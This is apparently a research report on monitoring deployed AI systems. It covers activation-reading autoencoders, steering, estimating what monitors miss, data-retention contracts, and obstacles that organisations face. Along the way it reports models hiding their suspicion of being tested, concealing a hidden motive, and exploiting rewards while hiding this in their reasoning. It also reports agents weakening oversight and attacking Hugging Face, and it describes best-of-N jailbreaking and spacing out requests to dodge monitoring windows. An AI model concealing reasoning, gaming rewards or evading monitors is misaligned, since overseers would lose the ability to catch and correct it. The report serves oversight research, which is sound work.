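Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that in the destructive-actions test, Claude never mentioned its suspicion that it was being tested. The measured rate of this suspicion was above 5% in ten of the 16 tests, and in seven of those ten Claude said nothing about being tested.

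Without the real sessions, nobody could tell whether 16% is high. They also showed that the method can mistake a conversation about tests for awareness of being tested, since both of the Claude Code sessions it counted as aware were about designing tests. With only 50 sessions, the true rate for Claude Code could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The figures are better for comparing groups than for estimating how often Claude suspects a test. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than Claude openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

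The method also takes a lot of compute, both to run and to train. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token session means generating about five million. Describing only 50 sampled tokens reduces this to 25,000, but a million sessions would still require 25 billion. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

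Developers may not have to retrain these autoencoders for every small model update. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model, which is some cause for concern because the leading deployed models are probably larger still.

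### When the descriptions are wrong

The verbaliser sometimes invents details. For example, given a text about Korean royal history, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its broad themes were right more often than its specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

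A reader can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain.

Critics' more basic objection is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a description is informative.

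The same paper argues that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only if the activations contain something the transcript doesn't reveal, such as a secret learned in training. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for such hidden knowledge. One of its tests uses English essays by people with nine native languages and checks whether descriptions of the model's activations reveal a writer's native language better than asking the model does.

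The Haiku audit is another test of this kind, because the model was concealing its motive. When agents couldn't search the model's training data, those with a natural language autoencoder found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for those using other tools. The autoencoder's descriptions clearly helped, but at least 85% of the investigations that used them still failed. Autoencoders that read activations from just before the model's midpoint revealed the idea of reward-model bias, but those that read a later layer didn't, so a developer who saves activations from only one layer could easily choose the wrong one.

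### From a correlation to a cause

Suppose a developer finds that harmful answers in real traffic are more common when a model is far from the assistant end of the axis. The model's position may cause the harm. Alternatively, distressed users may both move the model along the axis and ask questions that are hard to answer safely. In that case, pushing the model back wouldn't make its answers safer. More traffic of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because distressed users would still have both effects.

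Researchers settle it by changing the activations while keeping the text the same. This is called steering. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) gives the usual form:

new activation = old activation + βv

Here v is the direction for a trait, and β sets the strength and sign of the change along it. With β at zero, the model runs normally. The researchers then check whether behaviour changes, for example how much money the model shares in a game. It is best to do this on stored or invented sessions, because steering a live model would expose users to altered answers, and because the same session can be run offline many times with and without the change.

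Lu and colleagues tested the assistant axis in this way. They used prompts that push a model into a harmful character, which succeeded 65–89% of the time on the unsteered models. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers. They also developed a gentler method, activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

The axis v has length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the model is at 2, the formula adds 3 units of v to reach 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in two models without lowering their scores on ability tests. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the true reduction may be somewhat smaller.

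Researchers can also use written descriptions of a model's activations to steer it. In another test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Claude for an odd number while the system's instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of Claude's activations and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activations produced more odd numbers than adding a random direction did. The random direction is a needed control because any large enough change to the activations might disrupt an answer.

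Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the same direction caused the behaviour in the original session, because the model may have reached the same answer in another way. Strong steering can also push a model into states it would never enter in normal use. When Lu and colleagues pushed two of their models very far from the assistant end, the models began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. Some effects are also fragile. In the number test, small changes in the prompt altered Claude's choice, and the experiment didn't seem to work through the public API.

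An intervention outside the model can be more convincing. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it switched language. Nobody had asked the verbaliser about Russian, so its descriptions were stronger evidence than an answer to a leading question would have been. In one case the message mentioned vodka, so the researchers replaced it with champagne, and the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data for a cause and found questions that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

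### How much research uses live sessions

Few of these experiments used activations from real use.

| Experiment | Where the sessions came from |
|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, evaluation awareness | Real users who had opted in, Anthropic's staff, and tests |
| Goodfire, personal data | Invented messages for training, Rakuten's real users for testing |
| Karny and colleagues, trait displays | People taking part in a study |
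| Lu and colleagues, variation in activations | Public chat logs |
| Lu and colleagues, drift | Language models playing users |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, rigged tool and hidden motive | Artificial tests |

Even the evaluation-awareness study started from transcripts, so the researchers probably recomputed the activations afterwards. Goodfire's probes run on live messages, but they read a separate small model and reveal little about the one that answers Rakuten's users. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI probe the models that handle their own traffic, but they have mostly published how well the probes detect problems, not what they reveal about how the models work. The companies may have learned more than they have published.

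The studies give practical reasons for using other data. Karny et al. and Lu et al. needed access to activations, so they had to use open-weight models that they could run themselves. This meant they couldn't study users of the most widely used chatbots, whose developers keep the models closed. Goodfire couldn't see Rakuten's production data during development. Lu et al. acknowledge that their simulated users may not behave like people, and say that a study with human participants would help confirm the drift they found.

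## How does catching incidents differ from building understanding, and can one system do both?

Catching incidents and explaining a model's behaviour can both start from the same transcripts, but they differ in which sessions they need, how fast they run and which mistakes are acceptable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, defines monitoring broadly enough to cover both. One participant complained that it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and the answer depends on which of the two purposes the monitoring serves.

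| | Catching incidents | Building understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Mostly defined in advance | Often unknown until somebody finds it |
| Choice of sessions | The most suspicious ones | A random sample, or one with known chances of selection |
| Speed | Minutes, while someone can still act | Weeks or months |
| Cost of a missed case | Harm that someone could have prevented | A rate that is too low, which researchers can correct if they know the recall |
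| Cost of a false alarm | Staff time and interrupted work | A rate that is too high, which is hard to correct for rare behaviour |
| Retention | Long enough to investigate cases that surface late | As long as researchers want to compare models |
| Access | Responders need the account, the live session and system logs | Researchers can often use de-identified text, but may need the model's weights |
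| Changes to the monitor | As soon as an improvement is ready | Only with a way to link old and new results |
| Success | Someone stops the incident in time | An explanation correctly predicts what the model does in new cases |

### Targets, deadlines and old records

An incident monitor needs a definition of the problem and a plan for responding to flags. Without a plan, an alert only adds to someone's backlog, and a participant in the NIST workshops said the plan is often missing. Researchers can start with much less. Sheahan's judges looked for anything ChatGPT had done that might have upset users, without a list of failures to check. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies by asking the same question about whether to continue. This is a real flaw, though it doesn't call for an urgent security response, and a monitor that scored each reply separately would probably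 miss it.

Researchers also have more time. An alert loses much of its value once the agent has finished, but an explanation of why the agent acted is still useful a month later. Researchers can therefore use methods that are far too slow for live traffic, such as rerunning one session hundreds of times with a single detail changed.

Catching incidents and studying how models work may both require old records. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that a Claude model had sent a false report to the police. If a company deleted unflagged transcripts after 30 days, its responders would have no transcript to read in a case like that. Researchers who want to compare this year's model with last year's need to keep records even longer.

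### Which mistakes matter

Suppose checking an alert takes $20 of staff time, and missing a serious problem costs the company $20,000 on average. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above 20 / 20,000, or 0.1%. A good incident monitor may therefore be wrong about nearly all the sessions it flags, in which case counting its flags would greatly exaggerate how often the model misbehaves.

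In a study, errors about individual sessions matter less if researchers know how often they occur. If a monitor flags a share q of all sessions, with recall s and false positive rate f, then

true share = (q − f) / (s − f)

For example, if a monitor flags 3% of sessions, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, the true share of sessions with incidents is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. This corrects the rate but doesn't identify the sessions the monitor missed, so it doesn't help anyone harmed in them.

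The correction becomes unreliable when the behaviour is rare. If the monitor flags 0.1% of sessions and its false positive rate is 0.05%, the true share is about 0.06%. If the false positive rate is 0.09%, the true share is about 0.01%. Most tests would miss this difference in false positive rates, yet it changes the estimate fivefold. Rao and colleagues quote a participant who said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results, which is a serious omission when the estimates are this sensitive to small errors.

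### Estimating what a monitor misses

Suppose a monitor screens a million sessions and flags 1,000. People review these and confirm 400 real problems, so the monitor's precision is 40%. Its recall is unknown, because the other 999,000 sessions may contain problems too.

The reviewers then read a random 5% of the unflagged sessions, 49,950 in all, and find 10 more problems. Each session in this sample represents 20 unflagged ones, which gives these estimates:

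- Missed problems: 10 × 20 = 200
- All problems: 400 + 200 = 600
- Recall: 400 / 600 ≈ 67%

The flags alone would have suggested 400 problems, a third fewer.

An estimate based on ten cases is imprecise, because another sample of the same size might by chance have contained six or fifteen. The 95% range for the expected number of cases in such a sample is about 4.8 to 18.4, so the number of missed problems could plausibly be anywhere from 96 to 368. The monitor's recall could then be anywhere from 52% to 81%.

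Smaller samples quickly become useless for estimating how many problems were missed. A 1% sample would contain about two missed problems, and finding exactly two would give an estimated total anywhere from 24 to 722. At the 0.2% rate that Anthropic uses for some of its traffic, the sample in this example would contain none two times out of three.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers judge every session correctly. Errors in the random sample matter most because each one counts 20 times. If the reviewers mistake one in 10,000 harmless sessions for a problem, about five of the ten cases are false, the monitor missed about 100 problems, and its recall is 80%. If they instead overlook half of the real problems in the sample, the monitor missed about 400 and its recall is 50%.

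At ten minutes a session, people would need more than 8,300 hours to read the sample, compared with 167 hours for the flagged sessions. So a developer will probably give the sample to a reviewer model and have people check only the sessions that the reviewer model flags. The estimate then leaves out every problem that both the monitor and the reviewer model miss.

Sampling monitored traffic also cannot reveal problems in sessions the monitor missed, however large the sample. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring system. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that they found about 10% of the Codex traffic the system was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026.

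### A sample that serves both purposes

The reviewers don't have to give every unflagged session the same chance of selection. They only have to know each session's chance, π, and count every confirmed problem as 1/π problems:

estimated total = 1/π₁ + 1/π₂ + 1/π₃ + …

In the example, the reviewers read every flagged session, so each problem found there counts once. Each problem found in the 5% sample counts 1 / 0.05 = 20 times. With these weights, the total is again 600.

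Now suppose that 150 of the 200 missed problems are among the 50,000 sessions that scored just below the monitor's threshold. If the reviewers read 25,000 of these and use their remaining 24,950 readings on a random sample of the other 949,000 unflagged sessions, they would find about 76 missed problems instead of 10 for the same amount of work. Their estimate of the total number of missed problems would also be more precise, with a standard error of about 45 instead of 62.

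This design helps both people who want to catch incidents and people who want to measure them. It works only if the developer records each session's chance of selection and gives every session a chance above zero. An ordinary alert queue fails the second condition because sessions that score below the threshold never enter it.

### How flagged sessions mislead researchers

Flagged sessions can also misrepresent how a model misbehaves. Suppose the monitor in the example relies heavily on the chain of thought. The model wrote down what it was doing in 380 of the 400 confirmed cases, but in only 2 of the 10 cases in the random sample. A researcher who studied only the flagged cases would conclude that the model discloses 95% of its misbehaviour. Including the random sample lowers the estimate to (380 + 2 × 20) / 600, or 70%. The mistake would encourage the developer to rely even more on the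 chain of thought.

Selection can create patterns that don't exist in the traffic. Suppose 10% of sessions are very long, 10% involve passwords, and the two properties are independent. A monitor flags any session with either property. Among the flagged sessions, 10% of those that involve passwords are long, but all of those without passwords are long, because only their length could have triggered the flag. A researcher who sees only the flagged sessions might think that long sessions make an agent avoid passwords.

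In March 2026, human reviewers in OpenAI's internal monitoring saw only the interactions that looked problematic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. OpenAI reasonably argued that this limited how much of their colleagues' work reviewers had to read. It also meant that reviewers learned about the agents' behaviour mainly from sessions the monitor had chosen.

Public collections of incidents have a similar bias. A participant in the NIST workshops said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a rise in recorded incidents could simply mean that more journalists were writing about AI.

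### Where the two purposes conflict

Incident responders want to improve a monitor as soon as they can, but counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Suppose a model steadily causes 600 problems per million sessions. The old monitor catches half of them and a new one catches 80%. Confirmed problems rise from 300 to 480 per million sessions, so a chart would show misbehaviour increasing by 60% even though the model hadn't changed.

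Researchers can make the comparison fair by running the new monitor on stored sessions from the previous month. If it finds about 480 problems there too, the increase came from the monitor. They could also keep the old monitor running beside the new one, but this isn't enough when the monitored model changes. GPT-6 Astra writes out less of its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the same reviewer model would probably miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. Researchers therefore need to re-estimate the monitor's recall for each new model.

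Users and their tasks also change. OpenAI can hold the requests constant by replaying a fixed set of production conversations with each model, but the set becomes less typical of real use over time. Researchers also still need to grade the answers the same way each time.

Blocking an action protects people but prevents the behaviour that researchers want to study. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided that it should train its frontier models without live internet access. This is a sensible precaution, but ordinary training runs will no longer show what a model does with a real connection. OpenAI partly makes up for this by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break out of their sandboxes, which tests whether models can escape but gives little evidence about whether they would try without being told to.

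Monitors can also lose their value if developers use them to penalise a model in training, because the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting rewards while hiding this in their reasoning, NDTV Profit reports. When a training sample triggers a misalignment monitor, the company therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. Anthropic also says it doesn't train its models against its reward-hacking monitor.

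This policy keeps the monitors useful for both purposes, but the model still earns reward for behaviour the developer knows is bad, and training may strengthen that behaviour. The developer then has to remove the cause another way, for example by repairing the task so that cheating no longer earns a high score.

Engineers and researchers also have a smaller conflict over the missed cases found in a random sample. Engineers want to use them to train a better monitor, and researchers want to use them to measure its recall. Using the same ten cases for both would make the new monitor look better than it is, because it has already learned from them. The developer could split the sample in half, but if each half contained five cases, the estimated range for the number of missed problems would widen from 96–368 to about 65–467. Drawing a new sample after each update avoids both problems but requires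 more reading.

### How each purpose helps the other

The same ten cases show why catching incidents and building understanding should be connected. A monitor's confirmed alerts contain only problems it can already detect, so training it on those alone does little to improve it. Engineers can learn what to add by examining missed cases from a random sample.

Research can also supply detectors directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes built to detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be welcome. A signal that reliably appears with the behaviour is enough for a detector, but an explanation needs evidence that the signal helps cause the behaviour. Researchers can look for that evidence by changing the model's activations.

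OpenAI's auditor agents, which keep altering a task to make a model misbehave, help in a similar way. OpenAI tests whether its safeguards would still detect and contain the failures these agents produce. If the failures expose gaps in its fixed tests, the company checks the findings and writes new tests. Sheahan suggests using failures found in ordinary conversations to identify gaps in the Model Spec and to decide which cases need escalation.

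Incidents also contribute to research, as when OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests. Mowshowitz warns that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb." His warning is most convincing when a developer can detect a problem but can't explain it, as happened to OpenAI in October when its agents weakened its monitoring.

### OpenAI's two investigators

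OpenAI's internal system uses one stream of transcripts both to catch incidents and to build understanding. It separates the two purposes only when security and alignment investigators take over the flagged cases. Alignment reviewers also compare reports from different cases to find recurring patterns, according to NDTV Profit. They can therefore notice a recurring fault even if it is too minor to justify an alert.

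A random 5% sample of the traffic that the probes don't flag lets OpenAI estimate what the probes miss, as in the example above. But this sample goes to the reviewer model, and the investigators receive only what the reviewer flags. The alignment investigator therefore doesn't get a random sample of ordinary sessions, and it never receives a problem that the probes and the reviewer both miss. Staff use of Codex skips the probes, so the 5% sample gives no information about misses there.

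To measure how much the reviewer misses, OpenAI would need to examine some of the sessions the reviewer cleared. OpenAI says it evaluates the system partly by auditing current internal traffic. These audits could provide the missing estimate if OpenAI chooses the sessions at random and uses a different reviewer to judge them.

### Whether to share data, staff and tools

Some of the reasons for incident detection and research to share data are practical. Confirmed incidents are rare, and researchers who can't see them may spend their time on problems that hardly ever occur. Keeping one store of transcripts also costs less than keeping two, and leaves fewer copies of private text to protect.

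Researchers' knowledge can also help responders. Someone who had studied misaligned strategies might have recognised one in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack continue.

There are also strong arguments for separate teams. Alerts are urgent and research usually isn't, so a shared team will tend to put research aside whenever the alert queue grows. A team that gets credit for the incidents it catches also has little reason to look hard for the ones it misses, so it would be better for someone else to draw the random sample and calculate recall.

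The two purposes also differ in whether users can opt out. Sheahan could leave out people who hadn't agreed to this use of their data, but a misuse monitor can't, since a person planning harm could avoid it by withholding consent. If responders and researchers had the same access, either researchers would read conversations they had no permission to use, or the monitor would have to ignore those conversations.

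Sharing therefore makes most sense for the records. A developer can keep one protected store of sessions, each stored with its user's permissions and its chance of being selected. Responders can see whose account is involved when they need to act, while researchers get de-identified text from users who allowed it. Both groups can use the same software to record sessions and run probes, but researchers should have their own frozen copies of the monitors so that an urgent update doesn't ruin a long-term comparison.

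Staff are harder to divide. A large developer can have separate teams and occasionally move people between them, as long as a researcher who finds an incident in progress can page the responders. A company with two people for all of this work can't separate them, but it can set aside time every week to read a fixed number of randomly chosen sessions, however many alerts are waiting.

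## What keeps organisations from monitoring more, or better?

A team that wants to read a random sample of sessions needs the stored text, permission to read it and someone with the time. Many organisations lack at least one of these. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues is the broadest account so far of the obstacles to monitoring.

### What practitioners said and what papers said

The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for staff of US federal agencies (33 people), one for outside specialists (26) and one for NIST's AI Consortium (157). The report gives a total of over 250, although these figures add up to 216. The researchers also reviewed the literature, starting with 23 papers and reaching 87 by following citations and taking suggestions from participants. Two reviewers then sorted the statements by theme. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the anonymous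 quotations come from notes.

The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays up across its infrastructure
- human factors: how people and the system affect each other
- security: attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether the system follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: wider effects on people

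Security, which includes deceptive behaviour by a model, came up more in papers than among workshop participants, who talked more about human factors.

The report also distinguishes gaps (neglected areas), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions. For language models, the gaps include a poor view of a model's components and reasoning, and the barriers include a shortage of correctly labelled examples for checking monitors. The open questions include how often to monitor and how to combine automated and human review.

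The table separates the two kinds of evidence on the obstacles that matter most here.

| Obstacle | Workshop participants | Papers in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | It is hard to balance users' privacy against transparency | Timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even without a name |
| Split evidence | Nobody can see what outside applications do with an organisation's data | Developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information |
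| Open-weight models | They are harder to monitor and impossible to retract | There may be no central organisation to watch their use |
| Cost | Companies may avoid monitoring because of its cost | Computing needs may become prohibitive as systems grow |
| Responsibility | It is unclear who monitors and who acts on a finding | None cited |
| Staff | Experts are hard to hire, and existing staff are hard to train | Many federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms |

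The agreement between the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants suggested some of the papers and most of the quoted passages state concerns rather than measurements. Neither column shows how much monitoring each obstacle prevents. Companies' own policies and failures are more informative about that.

### Contracts that forbid storage

Many business customers have a zero-retention contract. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company doesn't store data from customers with this arrangement after returning the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement to customers it approves. For other API customers, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default.

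Zero retention prevents a monitor from comparing requests with one another, though a classifier can still score each one as it passes through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them have a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone looking at all 300 would spot the attack immediately, but a monitor that sees one request at a time has to recognise the successful one from its text alone. Stolen credentials pose the same problem, because each of the thief's requests may look ordinary unless it is compared with the account's usual traffic.

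In June 2026 Anthropic therefore began requiring business customers to accept 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Mythos and Fable. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes the company's admission that the policy would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors didn't follow, and in August OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep offering zero retention.

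Customers' objections were partly legal. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another firm hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and change its contracts with them. Some companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have clearance.

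Both developers have responded by moving the storage while continuing the analysis. Under Anthropic's scheme, prompts and responses stay for 30 days in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. Anthropic's software, run by the cloud provider, periodically scans them for signs of serious misuse. Metz reports that the customer gets an alert with details of the transcript, while Anthropic gets an alert without access to the text. An early version was due to start on 23 November 2026. OpenAI's scheme, Private Safety Processing, also analyses related interactions together. When it finds a risk, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

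These designs resolve most of the customers' objections, but they make the monitors harder to improve. A developer that can't read a flagged session doesn't know whether the flag was right unless the customer reports back. It also can't read a random sample of unflagged sessions, so it can't directly estimate recall. Its researchers also learn very little about how the model behaves in banks, hospitals and law firms. Published studies of real traffic already leave out most business use, and they will probably continue to do so if customers hold the logs.

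The length of the window is another weakness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues for storing data for a meaningful period without showing that 30 days is right. The company also does not say how much traffic its software analyses together. An attacker could space out requests so that no single window contains enough of them to look suspicious.

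Some traffic isn't stored for now. As of 24 November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* allowed eligible customers to use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new scheme reached them. Real-time classifiers still check these requests, but Anthropic can't run the slower search for patterns across them.

For some models, OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a particular customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. But OpenAI promises the customer written notice in advance. This is fair to honest customers whose accounts someone has misused, but it also warns customers who are themselves responsible for the misuse.

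### Evidence in several hands

Who holds the logs depends on how a customer buys the model. The retained data stays with Amazon if a company uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, and with Google if it uses Google's equivalent. Anthropic handles the data for customers of a different product, Claude Platform on AWS.

Suppose an online shop builds a refund agent on a model it buys through a cloud host, and connects the agent to an outside payment service. A customer persuades the agent to refund purchases they never made.

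| Party | What it can see | What it is likely to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Classifier scores and alerts, and sometimes the text | The customer's identity and purchase history |
| Cloud host | The stored prompts and responses | The shop's rules on refunds |
| Shop | The customer's account and the missing money | The model's activations, and similar cases at other shops |
| Payment service | A series of valid refund orders | The conversation that led to them |

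Each party could do its own job properly and still miss the fraud. The developer may see what looks like ordinary customer service, while the payment service sees valid orders. The parties could combine their records, but according to one paper in the NIST review, activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can legally share without consent. Outside tools add more gaps, because the data an agent sends to each one falls under that service's own retention policy.

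Contracts often make the customer responsible for monitoring. OpenAI, for example, makes companies with zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. This is partly reasonable, because the customer knows its users and OpenAI doesn't. But the customer probably has no probes, no trained reviewers and no experience of attacks on other companies.

Even within one organisation, records may be incomplete. Workshop participants said that some employees ask AI services work questions through personal accounts or devices, where their employer can't see the exchanges. They also said that logs are hard to collect from systems that run on many machines.

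### Models that other people run

With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone can run the model on their own computers. The requests and answers don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't monitor them or switch off a copy that someone misuses. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that people use retrained models to generate child sexual abuse material and that many organisations don't monitor for this.

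A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers may be able to monitor it instead of the developer. The company has the same text as any other provider and full access to the model's activations, so it could run the probes described earlier without the developer's help. A person running the model at home to plan a crime has no reason to run them, and this is the case that worries people most.

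Open-weight models also limit how strictly developers can usefully monitor closed ones. If a developer makes its monitoring much more intrusive, some users will move to an open model that nobody monitors. They could include people with bad intentions and people who value their privacy. Strict monitoring protects best when the closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can.

### Computing power and staff

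A developer has a limited number of GPUs, and any that run monitors aren't serving users. Probes need very little GPU time, but reviewer models need much more, particularly for long agent sessions. If a session grows to 100,000 tokens and a reviewer rereads all of it after every 10,000, the reviewer reads 550,000 tokens in total (10,000 + 20,000 + … + 100,000). Keeping the reviewer's attention cache between checks avoids the rereading but ties up GPU memory.

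Rao and colleagues cite a prediction by Baker and colleagues that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", either by deploying slightly weaker models or by spending more to run them. It isn't clear who would pay for this. Workshop participants said customers have no incentive to buy monitoring as an extra feature. Many of the benefits also go to third parties. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed by the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 but had no say in how much OpenAI spent on monitoring them.

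An organisation with enough money can buy GPUs faster than it can decide who is responsible for monitoring. Security teams watch accounts and networks, safety teams watch what models do, product teams hear complaints, and researchers want representative samples. An agent that contacts a forbidden server could concern all four. If each team handles only its own part, it may close the case without learning what the others know. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A monitor's owner may have no authority to stop a product or a training run, and the people who do may never see the alert.

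Few people have the skills to review difficult cases. Help Net Security observes that customers who hold their own logs now have to staff the alert queue themselves, so they face the same shortage. A large bank already employs people who investigate insider threats, but a smaller firm may give the alerts to whoever runs its computers. Since each firm sees only its own cases, its staff get little practice at recognising a rare attack.

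Administrative delays also slow research. A workshop participant complained that studies can wait months for approval even when they are exempt from the rules on human subjects. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how several of these obstacles combine. In August and September 2025, three separate server faults made Claude's answers worse. These were not safety incidents, but a developer would have to find a subtle safety fault in much the same way.

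| Fault | How long it lasted | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Servers meant for very long inputs received ordinary requests | From 5 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished the rollout on its own platform on 16 September | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens | 25 August to 2 September | Some users of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
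| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token | From 25 or 26 August, with the last confirmed rollbacks on 4 and 12 September | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

The first fault affected far more people than the share of requests suggests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The second and third faults did not affect other companies' cloud platforms, which made the complaints look even less consistent.

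Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups of users first. It says the evaluations were too noisy, and that Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. To see how noise could hide the first fault, suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model without the fault gets 80% of them right. The standard error of its score is about 1.8 percentage points. If the fault lowers accuracy on affected requests to 60%, the average falls by 0.16 points when 0.8% of requests are affected, and by 3.2 points when 16% are. One run of the benchmark could easily miss even the larger drop.

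The compiler bug was also hard to find because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it could change when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic's privacy rules then slowed its diagnosis of the faults. The rules restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic doesn't estimate how long this delayed the diagnosis.

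The main delay was probably in recognising the problem. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to a routine load-balancing change that day, which was sending many more requests to the wrong servers. Once the investigation was under way, the first fixes came within about a week. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status report, declared the matter resolved on 17 September.

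Software could also have done some of this work without anyone reading a conversation. A program can count Thai characters in answers to English prompts and report only the total. Anthropic has since begun testing for unexpected characters before it deploys changes. It also promised to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy, and to run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers, which requires no user text.

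### Monitoring by a hospital

An organisation that uses someone else's model has less information than Anthropic had. It may not know when the vendor changes the weights, and it usually has no access to the training data.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hospitals could get more from the evidence they have by grouping results by ability, such as summarising or translating. Hospitals traditionally monitor each AI tool separately because each one does a single task, but a language model does many tasks with the same underlying abilities.

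They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task. No single task produces enough errors to reveal a pattern, but the errors from all three show that omissions occur when the input is too long. The hospital then shortens the input for all three tasks.

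An invented example shows why grouping helps. Suppose each of the three departments' tasks normally produces four such errors a week, and one week each produces seven. If errors occur independently, a single task will reach seven or more by chance in about 11% of weeks, so no department has much reason to worry. The three tasks together would be expected to produce 12, and will reach 21 or more by chance in only about 1% of weeks.

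Grouping requires a central team, and departments may not want to give up control. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that the central team build each department the data views it needs, and that the hospital name someone accountable for finding the cause of a decline. They also recommend a cascade of automated judges and human reviewers, though very risky uses would probably still need their own checks.

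Two of the problems they describe are harder to solve with better software. Staff may write their own prompts for private use and never report them, so the hospital doesn't know there is anything to monitor. Staff may also lose the skill to do a task without the model, making the model hard to switch off when monitoring finds a fault. The researchers recommend regular practice without AI. All of this is a proposal, and the example doesn't show that any hospital has made it work.

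### The case for strict limits

People ask language models about illnesses, debts and failing marriages, and companies paste in contracts and unpublished results. A monitor that reads everything is a form of surveillance, even if its purpose is safety. Once a record exists, others may demand it for purposes the user never agreed to. Developers allow for this in their own policies, under which they keep data longer when the law requires it.

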